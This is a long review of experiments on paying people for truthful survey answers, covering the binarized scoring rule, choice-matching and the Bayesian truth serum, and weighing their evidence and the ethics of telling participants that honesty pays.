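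The binarized rule fails the indirect test, which compares information levels. The experimenters also tested it directly, without asking about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule. Participants knew the probability that the red ticket would count. When it was 20 per cent, 51 per cent of them chose a pair that was too close to the centre and 20 per cent chose one that was too extreme, so at most 30 per cent chose the best pair. When it was 30 per cent, at most 43 per cent did. Nobody had told these participants that any choice was best, so their choices show how people respond to the payments alone.

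The older quadratic scoring rule also fails the indirect test. In an online experiment, 39.2 per cent of reports were false when participants saw the incentives, compared with 25.6 per cent when they did not. Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum, a peer-based payment, uses the quadratic rule twice. If people misjudge a single quadratic payment that depends on a draw from an urn, they are unlikely to do better with the sum of two that depend on strangers' answers.

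### Choice-matching

Choice-matching is a peer-based rule that Cvitanić and colleagues designed in 2019 to be easier to explain. Each participant answers a question and then predicts how others will answer it. The payment combines the accuracy of that prediction with the average accuracy of predictions by people who gave the same answer. Participants therefore want to be grouped with good predictors, and they should expect people who think as they do to be the good predictors.

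In the candy game, children with M&Ms predict that 59 per cent of the others have M&Ms, and children with gummy bears predict 34 per cent. If the organiser scores predictions with the quadratic rule, a child with M&Ms expects the group that says "M&Ms" to average 0.76 points and the group that says "gummy bears" to average 0.69, so the child should expect to do better by telling the truth and joining the first group. This argument works only if children with the same sweet make the same prediction and the others are honest.

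The second question can be any decision, not just a prediction, as long as people who agree on the first question tend to decide alike on the second. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, used a donation decision instead in an online survey of Warsaw residents aged up to forty. Respondents first divided 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. They then stated the most they would pay in extra tax each year for solar panels in the city's public spaces. The solar programme was hypothetical, but the experimenters carried out the forest donations for a few randomly chosen respondents.

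Half the respondents just answered both questions. The others also learned that, for three people, the donation would be the average amount chosen by respondents who had given similar answers about the solar panels. The instructions explained that someone who cares little about the environment but exaggerates what they would pay for the panels could be grouped with generous donors and lose more of the 1,000 zloty than they wanted to. They also described the opposite case, in which a respondent understates the value.

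The explanation made the survey harder to follow. In the choice-matching group, 58 per cent of respondents said they "definitely" understood the instructions, compared with 81 per cent of the others. Including those who "rather" understood, the figures were 93 and 99 per cent, so few people felt lost. But no quiz checked their understanding, and the Pittsburgh experiment gives a reason to distrust such self-reports. In that experiment, 83 per cent of the students with full figures said they understood how their report affected their pay, against 70 per cent of those with only the assurance, yet the students with full figures misreported more.

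Besides understanding the procedure, respondents have to expect a positive correlation between the two answers. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked 166 other members of the same survey panel what relationship they expected, and entered those who got it right in a small prize draw. Among those who read a short description of the payment, 54 per cent expected people who gave more to the forest to offer more for the panels, and 25 per cent expected the reverse. With the full description, the figures were 50 and 29 per cent. The rest expected no relationship. The actual answers had a weak positive correlation of 0.145, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

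Lehmann takes this as a sign that the rule's key assumption failed. How badly it failed depends on the respondent. People who expect no relationship have nothing to gain from honesty, since every group looks the same to them. A generous donor who also values the panels, but expects most forest donors not to, does best by understating the value of the panels. Someone who cares about only one of the two and expects others to do the same still has a reason to be honest. The 54 per cent therefore shows that a large minority did not see the connection the instructions relied on, but not how many people could expect to earn more by being honest.

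Lehmann also found a loophole. A respondent who wants to raise as much as possible for the forest could claim to value the panels very little to join a group of small donors. Naming a large donation there raises the average that others in the group may have to pay. If selected to donate the small average, the respondent can still give the rest to the foundation privately. Most respondents probably wouldn't think this strategically for a small chance of selection, and Zawojska and Krawczyk note that a low perceived chance may have weakened the incentive.

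Choice-matching raised the average stated value from 198 to 300 zloty a year, and the median from 100 to 120. Zawojska and Krawczyk think the higher figures are closer to the truth, because people asked an open question about a tax may name a low amount to keep the tax down. They cite an earlier survey in which a different incentive-compatible design also raised the stated values. However, hypothetical questions usually produce values that are too high, and the longer instructions may have prompted people to think more about the programme. Nobody knows what the respondents would have paid, so the trial cannot show that the answers became more honest.

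### The case for simpler payments

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha reviewed methods for eliciting beliefs in 2021 and concluded that simpler methods do as well as complex ones. Lehmann quotes them as calling most peer-based rules "extraordinarily difficult to fathom". They considered choice-matching simple enough for researchers to explain why honesty pays, but the Warsaw trial suggests that even this view may be optimistic.

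Danz and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results. They doubt that people hold exact probabilities in their heads, or that payments can elicit them so precisely. They suggest asking for less information and making mistakes cost more. An organiser can ask which outcome is most likely and pay only if it happens, or ask for an estimate and pay if the true figure falls within a set distance of it. If testing a theory only requires knowing whether someone's belief is above 30 per cent, the organiser can ask just that. The original tournament study used a similar method, paying participants a dollar for correctly guessing their rank, and it found the gap in confidence that the fully explained binarized rule later hid.

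The evidence is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which incentive-compatible payments gave better data than other payments, and paying gave better data than not paying. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's online comparison, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, is less favourable. The binarized rule was among the complex methods they tested.

Payments are also harder to simplify when there is no outcome to check. Paying for a correct guess then becomes paying for an answer that matches another participant's (output agreement). This rule is easy to understand, but participants lose money by giving unusual answers, even true ones.

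Some newer designs try to avoid this trade-off by turning the payment into a bet. In a *Bayesian market*, participants buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of participants who buy it. Under the rule's assumptions, they buy only if their honest answer is "yes". In 2025, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a similar design, peer betting, with a full explanation of the rewards and no hint that honesty was best. Participants responded to the payments, which suggests that people can use a peer-based rule if the decision is simple enough. But according to Lehmann, peer betting lowered participants' self-reported understanding in the team's second study, which asked about breaches of safety guidance on infectious disease.

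### What an assurance asks participants to trust

Miller and colleagues thought that raters need not understand the formula, and Prelec suggested that researchers could leave the truth serum unexplained and assure participants that honesty would earn them the most. The Pittsburgh results seem to support this, as the students who had only the assurance were the most accurate. However, every version of that experiment included the assurance, so it shows that adding the figures reduced accuracy but cannot show how much the assurance helped.

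With the binarized rule, the assurance is true for anyone who wants the best chance of winning. A participant only has to trust that the experimenter has done the mathematics properly and will pay as promised. With a peer-based rule, it is true only if the other participants are honest and the rule's assumptions about beliefs hold. Lehmann points out that an organiser can never guarantee this in advance, and cites a study in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected rewards. The outside auditors that Miller and colleagues wanted could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that the other raters would be honest.

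Participants also can't easily tell whether the assurance is true, since one disappointing payment may just be bad luck. If people are honest only because of the assurance, the organiser would get the same answers without applying the formula. Lehmann worries that participants will eventually learn that the assurance is not quite correct and start to distrust researchers' instructions in general. He finds that researchers have hardly discussed the ethics of the practice.

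Danz and colleagues are uneasy too, even though their assurance was true. They call hiding the formula "jarring" in a field that pays people so that they respond to incentives. Few of their participants seemed to mind, and only one of the 60 students who were given just the assurance asked to see the details afterwards.

Their version with a verbal description is a compromise. It told students that the computer would draw two random numbers, and that they would win if the urn was red and their report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and their report was below the larger one. This gives the same chances of winning as the formula, so anyone who knew enough mathematics could check the assurance. The rate of false reports was not significantly higher than with the assurance alone. An organiser could describe a peer-based rule in the same way, but a participant who checked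 the mathematics would still have to guess what the other participants would say.

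## Telling people that honesty pays: tests with known answers

Telling people that honest answers earn more can only work if they believe it. Experimenters can test for this belief by asking questions to which they already know the answers, or by comparing what people say with what they do when real money is at stake.

### Claiming to recognise invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) gave participants a list of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken. Participants also estimated how many others would claim to recognise each item, because the truth serum's scoring depends on those predictions.

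The first experiment took place in laboratories on two university campuses, with 133 people and 72 items. The experimenters told some participants that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would each get $25. They asked the rest to answer honestly and gave $25 each to a random third of them. In both groups, some people also earned 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

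The second experiment was run online with 117 undergraduates, using 60 items and the same assurance. This time, truth-serum participants earned $1.50 for every point of information score, and after each item the screen showed what each answer was worth. The others earned a flat 25 cents per item. The extra payment for claiming to recognise an item was now 25 cents.

| Share of items that participants claimed to recognise | No truth serum | No truth serum, paid per claim | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid per claim |
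|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum made the most difference where participants had a reason to lie. Participants given the truth serum still said "yes" to real items almost as often as those given neither incentive, so they were not just answering "no" to everything. Some of the improvement probably came from participants taking more care, since those given the truth serum in the first experiment spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire (7:23 against 6:28).

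Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 54 per cent of students in the second experiment claimed to recognise "interjunction" as a language term, and 43 per cent claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film, both of which resemble real things. The truth serum may also have discouraged some true claims. Claimed recognition of Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, fell by 19 percentage points, and nobody can tell how much of that drop was due to less bluffing.

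In a later laboratory test with 70 people, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Everyone earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. People who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52 per cent of the invented items, while those with the truth serum claimed to recognise 21 per cent. Telling people that lying costs money clearly worked better than having them promise to be honest, but the test doesn't show whether the oath helped at all, because it had no comparison group without either treatment.

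### Coins and dice

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports much larger tests on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. The experimenters told 1,822 of them that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would receive a 50-cent bonus. They told the other 2,032 nothing about honesty.

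Honest workers would report about 50 per cent tails. Workers without the announcement reported 43 per cent, and those with it reported 47 per cent. If the only lies were tails reported as heads, workers misreported about 14 per cent of tails without the announcement and about 6 per cent with it.

In a second experiment, about 3,000 workers were asked to roll a die five times and were paid a cent per point. Again, workers who heard the announcement gave more believable reports, though they still reported too many high numbers. Some of them also saw each answer's current score on the screen. Their individual rolls looked slightly more honest than those of workers who saw no scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Higher pay alone did not help when the experimenters raised the pay of workers without the truth serum to match that of workers with it.

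In these experiments the announcement made workers more honest, but coins and dice are a poor test of the formula. Unlike a child who finds M&Ms in the candy game, a worker whose coin lands heads learns nothing about what other people will find. If everyone is honest and predicts 50 per cent heads, both answers have an information score of ln(0.50/0.50), which is zero. The theory behind the announcement then does not apply, because the formula gives no reward for honesty and the extra cent makes it more profitable to report heads.

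Frank and colleagues argue that the truth serum's main assumption held, because workers who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. But the same pattern would appear if people who lie expect others to lie too. Showing workers the scores also lets those who care only about the bonus pick the highest-scoring answer, whatever their actual result.

### Promises to donate

People often say they would give money to a cause and then don't when the money is real. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias. Experimenters can use it for another test of the truth serum, by checking whether the serum brings the average answer in a hypothetical vote closer to the average in a real one, though this can't show whether any one person was honest.

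In Weaver and Prelec's version, 114 members of an online panel voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. The result was binding for one group.

*A penny for your thoughts* (Barrage and Lee, 2010) had earlier tested a "faith-based" truth serum, so called because participants heard its purpose but not how it worked. Participants in China voted on giving 30 yuan, about $4.50, to one of two causes, according to *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Lee, 2023). Lee then ran a similar test online with 380 people, who voted on giving $5 to a children's cancer hospital.

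| Share voting to donate | Real vote | Hypothetical vote | Hypothetical vote with truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: arts funding | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: tents for disaster relief | 48% | 79% | 77% |
| Barrage and Lee: hotline for pollution victims | 32% | 83% | 55% |
| Lee: children's cancer hospital | 30% | 61% | 45% |

Weaver and Prelec conclude that the truth serum eliminated the bias, but their four groups averaged fewer than 30 people each, so the 3-point difference between the real and truth-serum votes has a margin of error of about 26 points. The truth serum did less well in the other tests. Averaged over Barrage and Lee's two causes, 40 per cent voted for a real donation, 81 per cent for a hypothetical one and 66 per cent with the truth serum, so the serum removed about a third of the bias. Lee found that it removed about half.

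Lee also tried a free alternative, a short text explaining that people answer differently when nothing is at stake and asking them to imagine that the vote was real. With this text alone, 48 per cent voted to donate, about the same as with the truth serum. With both the text and the truth serum, 29.5 per cent did, almost exactly the same as in the real vote.

The combined version told participants that they were more likely to win a bonus if they answered as if the situation were real. The formula doesn't guarantee this because, as Lee points out, if participants expect everyone else to answer with an imaginary situation in mind, doing the same can be their best strategy. So the combination probably worked because of what participants read rather than how the formula scored them.

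In another of Lee's experiments, the truth serum made almost no difference. Participants said how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 when the question was hypothetical, $5.03 with the truth serum and $15.61 when some participants would really have to give it up. The free text raised the median to $10.64. The $15.61 figure may be somewhat too high, because those participants also had to let the experimenter monitor their accounts. The truth serum's failure here is not surprising, because a payment can discourage lying and carelessness but can't correct a mistake that people don't know they are making.

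Neville (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, reviews two more comparisons with real behaviour. In a study of grocery shopping by Menapace and Raffaelli, the overlap between what people said they would pay and what they actually paid was 0.51 with the truth serum and 0.23 without it, where 1 is a perfect match. The truth serum lowered stated values for features that benefit society, such as environmental ones, but not for features that benefit only the buyer. Howie and colleagues' forecasts of how many people would adopt a new product were up to 36 per cent more accurate with the truth serum.

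### What participants were responding to

Participants in most of these experiments didn't know the formula and saw no scores before they answered, so the experiments tested only how people respond to being told that honesty pays. This applies to Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the coin flips, the dice rolls without visible scores and the arts vote by people who had no practice with the scoring.

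The announcement may have worked because people believed that honesty paid, or because they felt that somebody was checking on them. Frank and colleagues described their method to workers as "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", and they call the version without visible scores "BTS intimidation". They accept that its effect may come only from the threat of such an algorithm, and that the threat of an angry god might work just as well.

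The prediction question is another possible cause, because it may make people think harder about their own answer. It can't explain the results of Weaver and Prelec's first two experiments or the coin and dice experiments, because the comparison groups also made predictions. In the arts vote, only the truth-serum groups made predictions, so the question could have contributed to the effect. In Lee's donation experiment, participants made their predictions only after voting.

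In the coin experiment, a worker who reported five heads regardless of the flips would gain 2.5 cents on average. With a 50-cent bonus at stake, lying would lose money on average for anyone who thought it lowered their chance of the bonus by more than five percentage points. Even mild belief in the announcement should therefore have been enough to deter lying, but some workers still lied.

Few studies have asked participants whether they believed the assurance that honesty pays. Neville cites a survey on chicken welfare by Bennett and colleagues in which 59 per cent of the truth-serum group said they believed what the researchers had told them about the truth serum. It did not significantly change the answers in that survey. Neville tried to build trust by paying some participants a bonus halfway through a survey of 877 people on sensitive opinions, but this didn't make the truth serum significantly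 more effective.

### Bonuses for the top scorers

Prelec's proof is about the average score. But when only the top third of scorers get a bonus, participants should care about their chance of finishing in the top third, and the honest answer doesn't always give the best chance.

Suppose a participant needs ten points to reach the top third. Honest answers would almost certainly score eight points. A riskier set of answers would score twelve points one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of three. If the organiser pays for every point, honest answers earn much more on average. If only the top third get paid, honest answers almost never earn anything, while the gamble pays off a quarter of the time. Someone already safely above the cut-off, by contrast, should avoid risks, even ones that would raise their average score.

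Participants have many chances to gamble under the truth serum, because rare answers can score much higher than common ones. If everyone predicts that 60 per cent will give an answer, its information score can't exceed ln(1/0.60), or 0.51, even if everyone gives it. If everyone predicts 5 per cent for another answer and 15 per cent give it, that answer scores 1.10.

Participants who don't know the formula can't plan such gambles, so this probably didn't distort the answers much. But because such gambles are possible, an assurance that honesty gives the best chance of a bonus does not follow from Prelec's theorem. This problem affects Weaver and Prelec's first experiment and those of Frank and colleagues. Lee's donation experiment had an even sharper cut-off, with $20 for the top 5 per cent. Weaver and Prelec's second experiment avoided the problem by paying for every point. Organisers who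 prefer a fixed prize could pay in lottery tickets, as Miller and colleagues proposed for peer prediction.

### Whether the assurance is true

Weaver and Prelec's first experiment shows how much the truth of the assurance that honesty pays depends on other people's honesty. The experimenters used the formula to score everyone's answers, including those of people who had never heard of it. The table shows the average information scores for invented items.

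| Group | Claimed to recognise the item | Said they did not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| No truth serum | −0.70 | +0.21 |
| No truth serum, paid per claim | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Truth serum | −0.99 | +0.34 |
| Truth serum, paid per claim | −0.93 | +0.27 |

Among people who were paid to exaggerate and were not told that honesty pays, false claims scored higher than honest answers. So many of them exaggerated that claims to recognise invented items became more common than the group had predicted. Among people who were also paid to exaggerate but were given the assurance, false claims lost heavily. The assurance is therefore partly self-fulfilling. Honesty pays if most people believe the assurance, but the same formula can reward lying if most people ignore it.

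Honesty also didn't pay on every question. With no extra payment for claims, the truth serum's formula penalised false claims on 21 of the 24 invented items, but not on the other three. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is only about averages.

The arts vote is a clearer problem because the formula rewarded the answer that people tend to exaggerate. In the group without practice, votes to donate had an information score of 0.35 and votes against had −0.10. In the group with practice, the scores were 0.26 and −0.03. Honest opponents of the donation therefore earned less than people who said they would give, so the formula's rewards can't be what reduced the number of promised donations. If the experimenters had repeated such votes and shown the scores each time, participants might have learned to promise more.

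In the recognition tests, experience had the opposite effect. Among truth-serum participants in the second experiment who were also paid per claim, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points between the first item and the last. They may have been tempted to exaggerate at first, then seen that it cost them money. Telling people that honesty pays can probably keep working over repeated use if their scores usually confirm it, but the donation results show that an organiser can't assume they will.

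Weaver and Prelec reject the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers connect people to a fake lie detector, because they consider the deception ethically objectionable. Telling people that honesty pays under the truth serum is more defensible because a theorem supports the claim, but only where the theorem's assumptions roughly hold. Telling people that an algorithm can judge whether they report coin flips honestly is much closer to the fake lie detector. Lehmann's worry that people will stop trusting researchers applies most strongly to such cases. One safer option would be to tell participants only what the evidence supports, for example that honest people earned more in earlier surveys of the same kind.

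### Payments without an assurance

The best evidence for the formula itself comes from Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, which left out the assurance. The instructions said only that payments would depend on the participant's answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't mention honesty or MIT, and there was no prediction question. Participants answered the same 60 items as in the second experiment and learned their payment after each one. The payments came from the final scores of the earlier truth-serum group that had no extra reward for claims.

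These participants claimed to recognise 19 per cent of the invented items, compared with 24 per cent in the earlier flat-pay group and 13 per cent in the truth-serum group that had also had the assurance. The difference between the two truth-serum groups suggests that the assurance helps, at least at the start. False claims became less common as the survey went on, while claims about real items didn't change significantly. In the last quarter, the truth-serum group without the assurance made the fewest false claims of the three groups, although only the difference from flat pay was statistically significant.

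The opposite happened in Pittsburgh, where participants misreported more often after seeing their payments. The recognition task may be easier to learn from, because participants only had to notice that claiming to know unfamiliar things usually lost them money, and they had 60 chances to do so.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment had only 27 participants, and the flat-pay group came from a different experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The overall difference from flat pay was barely statistically significant. The test also appears to treat every answer as independent, even though each person judged 20 invented items, so it understates the uncertainty.

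The feedback may also have made people feel watched. Nobody had warned them that some items were invented, but losing money for claiming to know one could have revealed this. They might then have become more careful because they feared being caught, as people do when they fear a lie detector.

The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the theory, because the payments were fixed in advance and didn't depend on what the other participants in the experiment did. The scores already favoured honesty because they came from people who had received the assurance. A new group without that assurance would have to produce such scores itself. The first experiment suggests this could happen when people have little reason to lie, since false claims scored badly even in the group with neither the truth serum nor pay per claim. But when people earned money for exaggerating, the scores favoured false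 claims, so feedback could have taught them to exaggerate more.

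## Truth-serum surveys on sensitive and subjective questions

Prelec designed the truth serum for questions with no answer key, such as whether people have broken a rule in private or what they think about free will. Researchers who use it to ask about embarrassing conduct usually take more admissions as a sign of more honesty.

### Psychologists admitting to questionable research

In the best-known survey of this kind, published in 2012, researchers including the rule's inventor emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey listed ten questionable research practices, from leaving measures out of a paper to falsifying data. For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated how many other psychologists had and how many of those would admit to it.

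The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people according to their scores and promised each respondent a donation to charity instead. In the truth-serum group, respondents chose one of five charities and were told that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. They did not see the formula but got a link to Prelec's paper. The comparison group was told only that a donation would be made. The researchers hoped that lying would feel worse if it cost a charity money, and they did set the donations by the scores.

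| Practice, from least to most defensible | Admitted, comparison group | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Claiming without checking that gender and the like made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
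| Rounding down a p value | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Collecting more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

Admissions rose for nine of the ten practices, but mostly by a few points. Only two of the increases, for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction, were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons.

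Admissions rose most, proportionally, for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend. More honest answers would produce this pattern, because people have the most reason to hide their worst conduct. However, the pattern depends heavily on one item, falsifying data, which a few dozen respondents at most admitted to. Without that item, the correlation between defensibility and the effect of the truth serum falls from 0.68 to 0.57 and is no longer statistically significant.

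### Do more admissions mean more honesty?

There are good reasons to think the additional admissions were honest. Few people would confess to a shameful act they had not committed, and the instructions rewarded truthful answers rather than "yes" answers. In Weaver and Prelec's recognition tests, the same kind of announcement led to fewer "yes" answers, so it does not simply make people more likely to say "yes".

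But when few people have done something, even a few false admissions can change the result. If about one in ninety innocent respondents had wrongly ticked "yes", that alone would explain the rise in admitted falsification from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. False admissions misled researchers in Höglinger and Jann's dice game. They are less likely here because a plain yes-or-no question is much easier to answer than the crosswise format used in the dice game.

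Vague questions are a bigger problem. A psychologist may not be sure whether an old decision to drop some odd results counts as excluding data "after looking at the impact". Someone who has just read that an algorithm is scoring truthfulness may answer "yes", while a colleague with the same history says "no", and neither is lying. The extra admissions would then come from a stricter reading of the question.

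The wording of such questions can matter much more than the truth serum. The same researchers asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8, while those who could answer "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. When other researchers reworded the questions for German psychologists, fewer than 10 per cent admitted to leaving out measures, compared with more than 60 per cent in the American survey and 48 per cent in an Italian replication.

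A 2014 study of American university students found a similar rise in admissions. Students read about four offences, including drink-driving and cheating in an exam, and said how willing they would be to commit each one and how likely they were to get caught. Some were offered a bonus if their truth-serum scores were in the top third. For drink-driving and exam cheating, they reported more willingness to offend and a lower risk of being caught than students on ordinary pay.

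The truth serum also removed a correlation that criminologists often find, in which people who see a higher risk of arrest are less willing to offend. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt earlier surveys. But random answers also weaken correlations, so the missing correlation can't by itself show that the students were more honest.

An appeal to honesty may raise admissions as much as a truth serum does. For a master's thesis, *A non-monetary truth-telling incentive*, Schneider (2017) asked 736 students in Rotterdam about six kinds of questionable behaviour. Both the truth serum and an unpaid honour code led to more admissions than an ordinary survey, with no significant difference between the two. Weaver and Prelec's truth serum did far better than a signed oath, but their participants earned money for every false claim. An appeal to honesty may be enough where people lie out of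 embarrassment rather than for money.

Researchers still treat the 2012 survey as support for the method. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of what people consider fair in algorithms, lists it among the works that "validated and applied" the truth serum. The study also offers the top 10 per cent of scorers a $5 "honesty bonus".

### What people must believe about others

The formula rewards honest admissions only if people's own conduct affects how common they think that conduct is. Suppose all psychologists start out thinking it equally likely that 20 or 60 per cent of their colleagues have dropped inconvenient data. Those who have done it should treat this as evidence for the higher figure, and expect 50 per cent of colleagues to have done it. Those who have not should expect 33 per cent. If everyone else in a large survey is honest, a psychologist who has dropped data can expect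 an information score of 0.11 for admitting it and −0.19 for denying it.

Now suppose that this psychologist is ashamed, feels like a rare exception and is sure that the true figure is 20 per cent. If colleagues predict as before, the psychologist expects more from denying the practice (0.24) than from admitting it (−0.59). If people already know how common the practice is, they learn nothing about it from their own conduct, and the formula rewards honesty no more than it did with the coin flips.

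Schoenegger (2021) defends the assumption in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* by pointing to the false consensus effect, a well-documented tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views or habits. People in the majority and people in the minority both show it. This makes the assumption plausible on average, but the formula requires more than an average tendency.

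How well the formula works also depends on what causes the effect. Some psychologists attribute it to people's social circles, since those who cheat may know others who cheat. This explanation would fit the formula's assumptions. Others think that people are motivated to see their own behaviour as normal. If someone says "everybody does it" only as an excuse, the prediction doesn't reveal what that person really expects.

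Sensitive surveys pose a further difficulty because the formula compares what people say, not what they have done. A researcher who has falsified data may believe that fraud is common but that hardly anyone will admit to it. If colleagues predict more confessions than the survey receives, an honest confession scores badly.

### Changed answers to philosophical questions

Schoenegger proposed using the truth serum in experimental philosophy, where researchers ask the public to judge philosophical cases. In one case, Charlie wants to learn how to change a light bulb and happens to pick the only genuine manual from a shelf of fakes. Participants rate how much they agree that he now knows how to change one.

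In the study, 402 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, answered seven such questions. About half got the ordinary pay of 75 pence. The rest learned that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would get a further £1. They also predicted how other people would answer.

On the main test, the truth-serum group's answers differed significantly from the comparison group's on four of the seven questions. But that test treated the comparison group's answers as an exact benchmark, although they also vary by chance. A test that allows for chance in both groups showed significant differences on two questions, and a third test showed none.

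The answers also moved in different directions. In the light-bulb case, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 5 to 27 per cent. On a question about the nature of truth, people moved away from the middle towards both extremes. Schoenegger accepts that nobody can say in advance which direction is more honest, but still recommends the method, which adds about 30 per cent to costs. Even if the changes are real, they could come from the announcement, the chance of a bonus or the prediction questions.

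Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate the result and separate these causes. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the design and analysis plan before the researchers collected any data. They assigned 706 people in Britain to four groups, asked the same seven questions and paid everyone £1.15.

| Group | People | What participants heard about scoring | £1 bonus for the top third | When they predicted others' answers |
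|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 178 | Nothing | No | After all seven questions |
| Extra money | 185 | Answers scored for quality | Yes | After all seven questions |
| Prediction | 173 | Nothing | No | With each question |
| Truth serum | 170 | Answers scored for honesty | Yes | With each question |

The truth-serum and comparison groups did not differ significantly on any question, although one p value, 0.007006, was just above the 0.007 threshold. In the planned comparisons with the other groups, the truth-serum group differed from the extra-money group on two questions and from the prediction-only group on one. Schoenegger and Verheyen suggest that the parts of the method may interact in complicated ways. A simpler explanation is chance, since no two groups differed significantly on any question in additional tests that allowed for variation in both groups.

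Both studies measured the size of the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups answer identically and can rise to 1. The published averages are 0.117 in the original study and 0.087 in the replication, but they are not comparable because the first is based on the number of people in both groups and the second on the truth-serum group alone. The replication's average falls to about 0.06 when calculated the same way as the original's, and chance alone would produce roughly that value in groups of this size.

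That does not rule out a small effect. Ostojic (2022) published the reviewers' comments in *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design*. The statistical reviewer, Zoltan Dienes, objected that the study was too small to detect every effect of interest and asked for a more cautious conclusion. Schoenegger and Verheyen still count the result as a failure to replicate, but reserve judgement on whether researchers should use the truth serum.

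### Less agreement with undesirable opinions

Neville and Williams also tested a truth serum on sensitive questions. They asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The statements came from existing questionnaires on group inequality, the treatment of men, and older people. A higher total out of 50 meant more socially undesirable opinions, so they predicted that the truth serum would raise the total if it made people more candid.

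The survey had two parts, about 48 hours apart, and paid £1 in total. In both truth-serum groups, the top half of scorers in each part earned an extra 50 pence. One group received any bonuses at the end, while the other received any bonus for the first part before starting the second, to show that the researchers did pay. The comparison group also made predictions after each statement, so the prediction task can't explain the results.

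| Group | People | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 295 | 25.0 |
| Truth serum | 289 | 23.1 |
| Truth serum with interim payment | 293 | 22.9 |

The truth serum lowered the total by about two points, or 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.49. (The article also gives a "mean difference" of 0.68, which is a model coefficient equal to a third of the drop in points.) Neville and Williams had planned to test only for an increase, so by their own rules the result only fails to support the prediction, but a supplementary analysis found very strong evidence of a decrease.

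Their two main explanations are that participants may have given respectable answers because they knew researchers would examine them, and that a small bonus may not have made up for the discomfort of being frank. The first is plausible. Announcing an algorithm that detects lies could make people feel watched, which gives them reason to report coin flips accurately but may make them more guarded when discussing prejudice.

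The other explanation is that some of the statements were not really undesirable. Most participants were aged 25 to 44, and 59 per cent had a degree. In such a group, agreeing that younger people are usually more productive at work may be the conventional answer. If so, people who thought harder might have agreed less.

Answers differed significantly on four of the ten statements, and participants in the truth-serum groups agreed less with all four. Three of these were that men have worse job chances than women, that doctors spend too much time on sickly older people, and that younger workers are more productive. The fourth was that men are *not* particularly discriminated against. Disagreeing with that statement counted as undesirable, so the change there was in the predicted direction.

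All four changes therefore fit a general drop in agreement, regardless of the statement's content. Some careless participants agree with almost anything, and the truth serum may have made them more careful. Since agreement counted as undesirable on nine of the ten statements, less automatic agreement would lower the total without anyone becoming less honest. The response times only weakly support this explanation. One truth-serum group took longer than the comparison group on the first part, but the interim-payment group did not, and neither took longer on the second.

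### Small bonuses, distrust and mild questions

Defenders of the truth serum could argue that these studies did not test it fairly. Reviewers raised several of the same doubts before Neville and Williams collected any data, and Peer Community in Registered Reports (2024), which handled the review, published the replies.

One reviewer, Sarahanne Field, thought the planned bonuses were too small, and Neville and Williams doubled the maximum to £1. This let participants double their pay, though Weaver and Prelec had offered $25 in their first experiment. Small bonuses might explain why a payment has no effect, but they don't easily explain why it would have the opposite effect, and Frank and colleagues' bonus of only 50 cents made coin reports more honest.

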